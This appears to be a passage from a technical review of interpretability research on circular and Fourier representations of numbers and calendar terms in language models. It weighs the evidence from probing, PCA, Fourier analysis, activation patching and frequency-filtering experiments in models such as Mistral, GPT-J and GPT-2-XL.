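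A probe trained on the task might find a circle that matters only for that task. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral using the plane from the autoencoder cluster, which they had found without using calendar arithmetic. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the task-trained probe. When they applied the layer-8 versions of both to layer 6, the cluster's plane still gave −2.32, while the task-trained probe had almost no effect, at 0.029.

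These results show that the models use information in the circle at the input token. When everything else about the day is averaged away, the circle's two coordinates are enough for the later layers to identify the starting day. The experiments do not show whether the models need the circle when the rest of the vector is intact, because no experiment removed only the circle.

### Does the model rotate the circle?

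The interventions also do not show how the model adds. A model could read the starting day from the circle and look up the answer in a memorised table of 49 entries, and it would respond to a changed day in the same way as a model that adds angles.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions that no real day occupies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre and recorded the day with the highest logit. They concluded that the angle encodes the starting day. A lookup table that used the nearest day on the circle would also pass this test, because it would divide the plane into the same seven wedges.

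Engels and colleagues found some further evidence at the final token, where the model produces its answer. In Mistral's layer 25, they subtracted everything the starting day and the duration could each explain separately, and the remainder formed a very clear circle, ordered by the answer. They suggest that the later MLP layers may run something like the Clock or the Pizza, but they did not test either formula. A model that represents days on a circle would probably represent the answer on one too, however it computed the answer. The timing also counts against rotation in a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) could not reliably find the circle of answers at the final token until several layers after the model had combined its two inputs, apparently by ordinary base-10 addition.

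Researchers disagree about whether positions between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpret them differently. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

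Shifts along the circle also had almost no effect on the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues shifted the representation up to halfway to the next day, and the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a direction that lies outside the circle and separates early from late changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

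Gupta and colleagues then moved the day's vector around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2. The output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and changing quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. They found the same steps on calendar arithmetic prompts. Having seven states would not by itself rule out the Clock, since the toy network's inputs also occupied only 113 points on each circle. The steps are harder to reconcile with the Clock because its scores, cos(w(a+b−c)), change smoothly as a moves. A Clock could still produce steps if an earlier layer first moved each point to the nearest day.

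### Why the circles form

Modular addition was the toy networks' only task, so it is a natural explanation for their circles. Circles in language models may have a simpler explanation, which is how often words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive circles for months from these statistics.

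They start from the word embeddings of methods such as word2vec and GloVe. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and P(i) the overall frequency of word i. Their theory uses the matrix

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)],

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns the main eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of the embeddings is one eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues determine most of the shape.

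Karkada and colleagues assume that the value for two months depends only on the time between them, so March and April have the same value as October and November. They call this translation symmetry, and it approximately holds in Wikipedia. Under this assumption, the 12-by-12 matrix of values for the months is circulant, which means each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front.

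Multiplying this matrix by the wave cos(2πkj/12), where j is the month and k the number of cycles per year, gives for month i

Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i+d)/12) = cos(2πki/12) · Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12) − sin(2πki/12) · Σ C(d) sin(2πkd/12),

with d running once around the year, from −5 to 6. The last sum is zero, because months d steps ahead and d steps behind have the same C but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12). The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the same steps show that the sine wave is another with the same eigenvalue. For k = 1, the pair gives month i the coordinates

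√(λ₁/6) · (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)),

which are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

The circle stands out because the once-a-year wave has the largest eigenvalue of the non-constant waves when C falls smoothly with distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C falls evenly from 6 for a month paired with itself to 0 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is 14.9, λ₂ is 0 and λ₃ is 2. PCA leaves out the constant wave, k = 0, and the once-a-year pair accounts for 83% of the remaining variance.

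To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for 25,000 words directly from the co-occurrence matrix of English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text. They left "May" out of the PCA because it is also a common verb, and the other months formed the predicted circle. The language model Gemma 2 2B had a similar circle. Word2vec and similar models never add anything to a month, so a circle of months is not evidence that a model does modular addition, or that addition created the circle. A model may still use the circle, as the interventions in Mistral and Llama show.

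When Karkada and colleagues erased the co-occurrence information for every pair of months, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

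The same theory predicts an open curve for years, because 1999 does not lead back to 1900, so GPT-2's "circle" of years may be an arc. The evidence is also less direct for language models than for word embeddings, because Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with Gemma's but did not retrain Gemma on altered text. Their theory covers fixed word vectors, whereas a language model adjusts its vectors to the context. The theory does not yet explain why the arrangement of months in Gemma becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

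## When a circle or a periodic spike is an artifact

The months in word embeddings form a real circle, though it has nothing to do with addition. Other apparent circles and periods come from the method of analysis, and the vectors may contain no such structure. Each standard method can produce these artifacts, and for each method a test can detect them.

### How PCA bends a line

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) measured how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed over 669 roll calls in 2005. It then applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that plots items so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities. Each party formed a horseshoe, and PCA gave a similar picture. Political opinion does not wrap around, and the paper reproduced the shape with a model that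 places each party's members at equal intervals along a line from left to right.

The bend comes from the distant pairs. Diaconis and colleagues used the dissimilarity 1 − exp(−d), where d is the distance along the line. This is almost equal to d for close pairs but grows more slowly for distant ones, because they considered the disagreement rate most meaningful for small differences. No straight line can match distances that flatten out like this, so the best two-dimensional picture curves. For a member at position x, between 0 and 1, the two coordinates are approximately

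√0.07 · sin(3.67(x − ½)) and √0.02 · cos(6.39(x − ½)).

Both coordinates are waves, although nothing in the model oscillates. From one end of the line to the other, the cosine completes a full cycle and the sine little more than half of one, whereas on a true circle they would have the same period. The ends of the line are also 0.51 apart on a figure only 0.53 wide, but on a closed circle they would be next to each other.

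Number vectors don't have to lie on a line for this to happen. It is enough that they change gradually from one number to the next. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out an extreme case, a random walk in which every point is the previous point plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, and the walk is long, the k-th principal component at step t of n follows

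cos(πkt/n), with a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

The first component therefore holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, so noise alone can produce an arch. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

Other pairs of components are more misleading. For example, the plot of the second and third crosses itself once, so the middle two-thirds of the walk forms a closed loop with a tail at each end. Engels and colleagues usually found their calendar circles in the second and third components, so they needed to rule out this kind of loop.

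Maxwell Shinn (2023) called such waves phantom oscillations. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that methods like PCA optimize a particular statistic of the data, and that the result may not match the most intuitive explanation.

As with the months, the principal components are waves because similarity depends only on distance. On a ring, the waves come in sine-and-cosine pairs with the same period and variance, while on a line they come one at a time, each with half a cycle more than the one before. In the random walk, the first has four times the variance of the second. To tell a ring from an arch, one can check whether the ends meet and whether the two waves have the same period and similar variance.

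The weekday representations pass the first check, though GPT-2's representations of years may not. The angles Gupta and colleagues measured between neighbouring days are fairly close to 51°, the angle between neighbours when seven points are evenly spaced on a closed ring.

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the nearly straight first principal component of GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 as evidence of a number line. But the first component of a random walk is also nearly straight. It is half a cosine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.986. The second component of a 100-step walk is cos(2πt/100), a wave of period 100. A gradual drift in the representations could therefore produce much of what looks like a line and a large circle. Such a drift would also produce a half-circle like the one Levy and Geva found for 0 to 99 in Llama 3 8B.

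Smoothness does not explain the short periods. In a 100-step random walk, a wave of period 10 would be the 20th principal component, with about 0.15% of the variance. Smoothness does not explain the toy network's circles either, because even the slowest of its five main waves completes 14 cycles over the range.

### A straight line has a Fourier spectrum too

The Fourier transform treats a range of numbers as one cycle of a repeating pattern. A line that rises from 0 to 99 therefore becomes a sawtooth wave that drops back to 0 after 99, and a sawtooth contains waves of every available period.

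Their sizes are easy to calculate. Suppose that one coordinate of a model's vectors is simply n, for n from 0 to N − 1. Let z = exp(−2πik/N), where k is the number of cycles over the range, and let S be the sum of n·zⁿ. Subtracting S from zS cancels nearly every term and leaves (z − 1)S = N. Since the magnitude of z − 1 is 2 sin(πk/N), the magnitude of the Fourier component, without the factor 1/√N that some researchers include, is

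|S| = N / (2 sin(πk/N)).

With N = 100, the line's Fourier magnitude is about 1592 at period 100, 162 at period 10, 85 at period 5 and 50 at period 2. The wave of period 100 accounts for 61% of the line's variance, even though the line never repeats. We should therefore expect a large component at period 100 from any model that stores the approximate size of a number.

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 must come from something other than a line, because they rise well above their neighbours and a line's spectrum slopes smoothly. Around period 10, for example, a line's magnitudes at 9, 10 and 11 cycles are 179, 162 and 148.

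Fitting a line and a wave together, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, only partly solves the problem with long periods when the data cover a single period. From 0 to 99, the sine of period 100 has a correlation of about −0.78 with the number itself, so the regression can substitute some of one for some of the other. This helps explain why the fitted directions for the two overlap in GPT-J. The cosine has almost no correlation with the line, but the arch from PCA can look like a cosine.

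Testing a range several times longer than the period would give better evidence. If the circle is real, 117 should fall at the same position on it as 17, but farther along the line. GPT-J is a poor model for this test because its representation changes abruptly at 100.

### Probes that can fit anything

Training a circular probe on seven weekday vectors of 4,096 values each means solving seven equations with 4,096 unknowns for each of the probe's two coordinates. Unless the seven vectors are linearly dependent, which would be unusual, an exact solution exists for any targets. The probe could therefore place the days on a circle in calendar order, on a circle in alphabetical order, or in the shape of a star.

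Engels and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only five principal components, but five is still a lot for seven points, which span at most six dimensions after their average is subtracted. If we placed the days around the circle in random order, a linear probe with five inputs would still explain 5/6 (83%) of the variance in the targets on average. For twelve months the figure is 5/11 (45%), so a good fit is stronger evidence for months than for days. These figures treat each day or month as a single point, ignoring variation between prompts.

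The probe's fit is therefore poor evidence for the weekday circle. The sparse autoencoder's clusters are better evidence, because the days came out in calendar order even though the autoencoder had no day labels and no circular target.

With more examples, researchers can train a probe on some numbers and test it on others. Levy and Geva trained their probes on fewer numbers than each vector has values, so the probes could probably have fitted those numbers perfectly however the model encoded them. Their evidence is the probes' high accuracy on numbers not used in training.

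A probe that predicts points on a circle from 100 activation coordinates could fit all 100 numbers exactly, in any order. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from the helix's functions, which leaves much less freedom to fit the data by chance. Each activation coordinate has 100 values, one per number, and the formula has only eight functions that vary. If the order of the numbers were random, those eight functions would explain about 8% of the variance on average.

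They also used two controls on GPT-J:

- **Held-out numbers.** They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers, used the formula to generate vectors for the remaining 20%, and patched those vectors into the model. The generated vectors still restored the right answer better than a baseline made from principal components.
- **Shuffled order.** They fitted the same formula after randomly reordering the numbers. Patching with this helix had no meaningful effect on the answer, so the formula is not flexible enough to capture the model's vectors in an arbitrary order.

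Neither control establishes the shape of the curve at period 100. When 47 is left out, 46 and 48 remain, and any smooth curve through them will pass close to 47. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried leaving out the numbers that end in 3, but that test has the same weakness. Leaving out a whole stretch, such as 80 to 99, would be a stricter test. Shuffling destroys all order at once, so it can distinguish a helix from a random arrangement but not from an open curve.

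The held-out test is much stronger for the short periods. With a period of 10, the fit predicts the position of 47 on the circle from 7, 17, 27 and other numbers ending in 7, most of which are far from 47 on the number line.

### Fourier spikes without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues showed that a spectrum can have a clear peak at period 10 even when the model's vectors don't group numbers by their last digit. In their simplest example, which involves no model, they counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs as a token in a large collection of web text and took the Fourier spectrum of the counts. It had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often. But each number's count is a single value, and a linear probe could not use it to recover the last digit.

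Their first theorem explains the gap. Let N be a multiple of T, and divide the numbers from 0 to N − 1 into T classes by their remainder modulo T. Let Φ_T be the total Fourier power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ_T is zero, the average vector is the same for every class, and a linear probe that relies on differences between those averages can do no better than guess.
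2. For any T of at least 2, any amount of power C and any small margin ε, there are vectors with Φ_T greater than C from which no linear classifier can read the remainder with accuracy above 1/T + ε.

Both parts rely on the fact that the variance of the class averages, summed over all coordinates, equals Φ_T/N. The power at these frequencies therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but a classifier also needs the members of each class to be close to their average.

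To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before n. They give it a single coordinate:

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The constant A sets the distance between the class averages, so it alone determines Φ_T. The constant B only spreads out the members of each class. If B is small, the numbers form ten tight groups along the line, one for each last digit. If B is greater than (T − 1)A, each block of ten numbers lies wholly beyond the previous one, so the last digits run 0, 1, 2, …, 9, 0, 1, 2 and so on along the line.

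A linear classifier for T classes can cut a line into at most T intervals and assigns one class to each. In every complete run from 0 to 9 inside an interval, it gets exactly one number right. It can gain at most T − 1 further correct answers from incomplete runs at the boundaries, which limits its accuracy to

1/T + (T − 1)/N.

For the last digit of 1,000 numbers, the limit is 10.9%. The ordinary number line is an instance of this construction, because e(n) = n when T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10. A model that stored numbers on a perfectly straight line would have Fourier power at period 10, but no linear probe could read the last digit from that line.

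Another example from Fu and colleagues shows that a spike can be misleading, which the number line alone doesn't show because it has power at period 10 but no peak there. This example has A = 5, B = 31 and N = 1,000, and the formula gives it about 2.6 times as much power at period 10 as at the neighbouring frequencies. But 6 is at position 30 and 10 is at position 31, so numbers with different last digits are thoroughly mixed, and the best linear classifier performs close to chance.

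### The same spikes in different architectures

Real vectors have many dimensions, and a probe can ignore those in which a class is widely spread. Whether this works depends on the directions of the signal and the spread. To see what happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Most had about 300 million parameters, and all used a tokenizer that gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. The networks included a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network, the recent Gated DeltaNet and the older LSTM. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a summary forward.

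The team measured each probe's success with Cohen's kappa, κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy.

| Source of the number vectors | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Token frequencies alone | chance | chance |

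A κ of 85% for T = 10 means that the probe read the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. The LSTM had even more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, yet its probe did no better than guessing. The difference between the architectures is slightly smaller than this comparison suggests, because Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM with the AdamW optimizer and the transformer in the table with Muon. With AdamW, the transformer's κ was 72%, still far above chance.

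The difference lies in the spread within each class. Let S_B be the covariance matrix of the class averages and S_W the covariance matrix within the classes. In the best single direction, the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them is λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), where λ_max means the largest eigenvalue and λ_min the smallest. Fu and colleagues prove that

Φ_T / [N(T − 1) · λ_max(S_W)] ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / [N · λ_min(S_W)].

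In the LSTM, the largest eigenvalue of S_W was 8,569 times the smallest. For T = 10, this makes the upper limit about 77,000 times the lower one, so the Fourier power barely narrows the range of possible values. The measured ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. When the team added residual connections, which pass each layer's input directly on to its output, the largest eigenvalue of S_W fell to 1,048 times the smallest and the probes began to work. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

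Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and the results are reassuring. For remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, κ was at least 98%. Remainders modulo 7 are a useful control, because a probe that succeeded merely by having thousands of inputs should succeed there too. Seven of the eight models stayed near chance on them. DeepSeek-V3, the largest, reached 84%, so it holds periodic information that has no obvious connection with decimal notation.

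Fu and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition among the studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. The criticism applies only weakly to that work, because Nanda and colleagues also deleted the frequencies from their toy network and measured how much worse it performed.

A probe can recover remainders perfectly even if the model does not arrange them on a circle. A model could give each last digit its own direction, unrelated to the other nine. A linear probe would recover the digit easily, and so would a circular probe, because a linear map can send ten independent directions to any ten points in a plane. Levy and Geva's circular probes could therefore have scored highly even if the model's digits had no circular order. Training the same probe with the digits scrambled around the circle would test this, since ten unrelated directions would fit any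 order equally well.

The Fourier spectrum can also help show whether a circle is an artifact. If a model represented the ten digits as unrelated directions of equal length, the spectrum would have as much power at periods 3⅓ and 2½ as at 10, 5 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified only 2, 5 and 10 as prominent short periods in GPT-J, which suggests that its digit representations have some circular order.

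### When patching a subspace misleads

Interventions are used to settle questions that observation cannot, but they can also mislead. Researchers often patch only a subspace (a few directions within an activation) and leave the rest unchanged. If the output changes as predicted, they conclude that the model stores the relevant information in that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be false.

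Their explanation begins with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- Unit 1 holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected from the output.
- Unit 2 always holds 0. Its output weight is 2, so it could affect the output but never does. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant.
- Unit 3 holds x and has an output weight of 1. It does all the work.

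With x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. We then patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input. But the patch doesn't change unit 3, which is the only unit that carries the input to the output in a normal run. The difference between the runs came from unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch moved it into unit 2, which is normally dormant.

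This can easily happen in the hidden neurons of an MLP. Each MLP in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, but they write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so at least 12,288 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues found the problem in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone. The model should answer "Mary". They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would change the answer, and found one in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to this task.

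One warning sign is that patching a single direction changes the output more than replacing all the units that contain it. In the tiny network, replacing both units 1 and 2 leaves the output at 1, while patching one direction within them moves it to 5. Makelov and colleagues also split a direction into the part that the output weights map to zero and the remainder, then patched only the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, the information came from the part mapped to zero.

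Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the splitting test also rejects sound explanations. In the tiny network, unit 3 is clearly the correct unit to patch, and patching it moves the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the part of that direction that affects the output moves it to just 1.8. But this result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output to 5, and the same happens with the misleading direction. A network with a single output is too small to show whether the test works.

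Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. They prefer to count how often a patch produces the exact answer the proposed explanation predicts. For the MLP directions, this happened in 0% to 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had relied mainly on shifts in the logits, which can be large without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues think the search failed to find any relevant structure.

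The two teams agree that such directions should be common in MLP layers, but disagree about whether to call them illusions or facts about how networks represent information. On either view, a patch to the number circles shows that a direction can change the answer, but researchers need further evidence to show that the model relies on that direction in normal runs.

The best-known circle experiments, by Engels and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark, avoid the worst conditions. Both teams patched the residual stream, the latter when testing the helix, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patches there are less prone to the problem. The two teams also fitted their circles to the representations rather than searching for directions by their effect on the output. But they measured success mainly by average logit differences, so the objection about exact answers still applies. Levy and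 Geva counted exact answers, and their edits usually failed to produce the intended number.

### What each circle has been tested for

Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models for remainders, including a close relative of the Llama model in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study but not GPT-J. They also suggest testing whether weekdays and months can produce spikes without readable classes, as numbers do in the LSTM.

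| Circle | Supporting evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, periods 2, 5 and 10 | At least ten turns between 0 and 99; held-out numbers; shuffled order; patching | Whether a probe can read the remainders in GPT-J itself |
| GPT-J, period 100 | Held-out numbers fall on a smooth curve; patching as part of the helix | Whether the curve closes at 100 and repeats afterwards |
| Digits, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | Held-out numbers; poor results in most other bases; edits to single digits in Llama | Whether digits in scrambled order would fit as well |
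| Weekdays and months, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Clusters found without labels in Mistral; patching in both models | Whether removing only the circle would harm the answers |
| Years, GPT-2 | A cluster found without labels | Whether the ends meet; whether the model uses the curve |

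## Removing frequencies from GPT-2's addition

The calendar experiments replaced points on a circle but never deleted the circle alone. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the first deletion experiments on ordinary addition in a pretrained language model, described in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They filtered selected frequencies out of GPT-2-XL while it was adding and recorded which sums it got wrong.

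### The model and the task

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on addition problems. Its tokenizer gives each number up to 520 its own token, so they limited each number being added to at most 260 to keep every answer to one token. The questions used five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:".

The dataset had 27,400 questions for training and 3,420 each for validation and testing. The total is close to the number of possible pairs if 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 count as one, so few test questions can be training questions with the numbers swapped. After 50 passes through the data, the model got 99.74% of the test questions right.

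### Reading the answer layer by layer

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, GPT-2-XL's answers were seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the right number. Zhou and colleagues take this gradual convergence as a sign that the model calculates the sum rather than retrieving it from memory in one step.

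Each layer adds its outputs to the stream, so the same matrix can show how much a single MLP or attention layer directly raises or lowers each number's logit. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 favoured numbers with the same remainder as the answer, 108, modulo 5 and 10. Many MLPs also favoured numbers close to 108, whatever their last digit. Zhou and colleagues call favouring numbers near the answer "approximation" and favouring numbers with the right remainder "classification".

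Zhou and colleagues then took the Fourier transform of these contributions over the 521 candidate answers from 0 to 520, whereas the spectra of GPT-J's representations ran over input numbers. Wave number k has a period of 520/k. They count waves with k of at least 50 as high-frequency, which means periods of 10.4 or less and so narrowly includes period 10. Averaged over the test questions, both the MLP and attention outputs of the last 15 layers had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the MLP outputs also had strong low-frequency waves.

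The peaks alone are weak evidence. GPT-2 normally uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and Zhou and colleagues found peaks at the same four periods in its number embeddings. Multiplying almost any vector, even a random one, by such a matrix gives logits with peaks at those periods. Fu and colleagues, a team that includes all four researchers from the GPT-2 study, later listed that study among those that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra.

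GPT-2-XL puts the crests of the waves on the right answer, though, which a random vector would not do. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 2 in the layers' outputs, the model still got the answer's parity right 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, the model missed the exact answer more than 96% of the time, but its predictions formed a bell curve around the right answer.

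### How an estimate and a remainder pick out one number

For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the slow waves together give an estimate of 111, which is 3 too high, and each candidate answer loses 0.05 points for each unit it is away from 111. A wave of period 10 then adds cos(2π(c − 108)/10) to the score of each candidate c.

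| Candidate | Score from the estimate | Score from the period-10 wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | −0.65 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 107 | −0.20 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 108 | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 109 | −0.10 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 111 | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 118 | −0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The estimate alone would give 111, and the period-10 wave alone would favor 98, 108 and 118 equally. Together they give 108, as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from it. If the estimate were 114, the total would be 0.80 for 118 and 0.70 for 108, so the model would answer 118, which is exactly 10 too high.

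This also explains why the slow waves can be imprecise. Zhou and colleagues point out that placing the crest of a period-520 wave exactly on the answer requires distinguishing 520 cases, while a period-2 wave requires distinguishing only two.

### What the filters removed

Let x be the output of one MLP or attention layer at the final token, W the unembedding matrix for the number tokens, and F_S the sine and cosine waves at the frequencies to be removed. The filter replaces x with the vector y that

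minimises ‖x − y‖² subject to F_S W y = 0.

Here y is the closest vector to x that makes no direct contribution to the number logits at those frequencies. The filter computes y by a projection that removes a fixed set of directions from x and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhou and colleagues applied the filter to the outputs of all the attention layers, all the MLPs, or both, and measured accuracy on the test questions.

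| Filtered outputs | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Both removals caused the expected kinds of error. Without low frequencies in the MLP outputs, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. Without high frequencies in the attention outputs, every error was smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly use low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly uses high frequencies to determine the remainder.

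Removing the low-frequency waves deletes 98 of the 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2-XL's residual stream, a sine and a cosine for each of 49 waves. Removing the high-frequency waves deletes about 420. For the MLPs, the smaller deletion did far more damage, so the amount deleted can't explain the result. For attention, the larger deletion did more damage. Deleting an equal number of random directions would show how much of the drop to 78.36% is specific to the waves, although the small errors already suggest that much of it is.

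Attention and the MLPs also divide the work less cleanly than the summary suggests. Removing high frequencies lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points when done only in attention, by under 2 when done only in the MLPs, and by 73 when done in both. The MLPs must therefore supply remainders too, and they are enough to keep most answers right when attention can't supply them. The overlap is similar for low frequencies. Accuracy is 35.89% when they are removed only from the MLPs and 5.94% when they are removed from attention as well. The June 2024 preprint credited approximation primarily to "the MLP modules alone", while the published version adds that attention contributes.

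The filter also doesn't show where the model computes a remainder. It deletes what a layer writes at the final token, and an attention layer may only be copying something an MLP computed earlier. In "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", several tokens follow the 93, and the MLPs at any of them could already have combined the two numbers. The results are good evidence that attention outputs carry the remainder to the final token, but weaker evidence that attention performs the modular addition.

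The filters mostly test the readout. GPT-2-XL's final logits contain waves that peak at the right answer, as the toy network's do, and the model needs these waves to add correctly. The toy network could use fast waves alone because its whole answer was a remainder. Filtering doesn't show how the codes for 15 and 93 become a code for 108, so it can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, or either from a table of remainders.

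### The same network without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues also trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on the same addition questions from random initial weights. It answered 94.44% of the test questions correctly after 500 passes through the training data, ten times as many as for fine-tuning. Neither its number embeddings nor its layers' outputs had the high-frequency peaks. The MLP in layer 40 alone determined the answer. Every prediction was within 2 of the right number, and many of the wrong ones were off by one. They interpret this as the model approximating the answer without modular addition.

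If that is right, approximation can be far more precise than GPT-J's number line. A network trained only on addition can apparently learn to represent the size of numbers precisely enough to reach 94% accuracy. The result also shows a difference between ordinary addition and the toy task, because this large network, trained on sums that never wrap around, did not learn the circles that small networks often learn from modular addition.

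To find out what pretraining contributes, the team trained GPT-2-small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) on addition from scratch. It reached only 53.95% accuracy. They then froze the token embeddings from the pretrained model and trained all the other weights from random values. Accuracy rose to 100%, training converged much faster, and the result held for all five random seeds. The outputs of most layers also had peaks at the same periods as before.

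The problem with shared matrices also applies to these last peaks. If the team kept GPT-2's usual arrangement, the frozen embeddings also served as the unembedding, which would produce peaks in the logits by itself. Sharing the matrix does not explain the gain in accuracy, though. That gain shows that pretrained embeddings contain something very useful for addition, and periodic structure is a good candidate. But Zhou and colleagues saw numbers cluster in the embeddings by magnitude as well as by whether they are multiples of 10. Deleting only the periodic components from the embeddings before training would separate the effect of periodic structure from that of magnitude.

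Such features could also come from sources other than pretraining. Fu and colleagues later trained networks from scratch on one-token sums and found that the networks' representations depended on the optimizer.

### Does this describe models without fine-tuning?

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on models they had not fine-tuned. GPT-J and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 couldn't do the task from the question alone, so each prompt included four solved examples. In both models, the MLP and attention outputs had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 over the last 15 layers.

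The team also looked at wrong answers, including those from three closed models whose internal activity they could not inspect. They gave the closed models no solved examples.

| Model | Errors that were multiples of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |

If errors had random sizes, only about 10% would be multiples of 10. The pattern fits a correct remainder and a poor estimate, but it also fits other methods. A child who adds in columns and forgets to carry a ten is wrong by exactly 10, and a model that stores each digit separately and misreads the tens digit is wrong by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that Fourier features play a role in the closed models. They did not report filtering GPT-J or Phi-2, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the results on larger base models preliminary.

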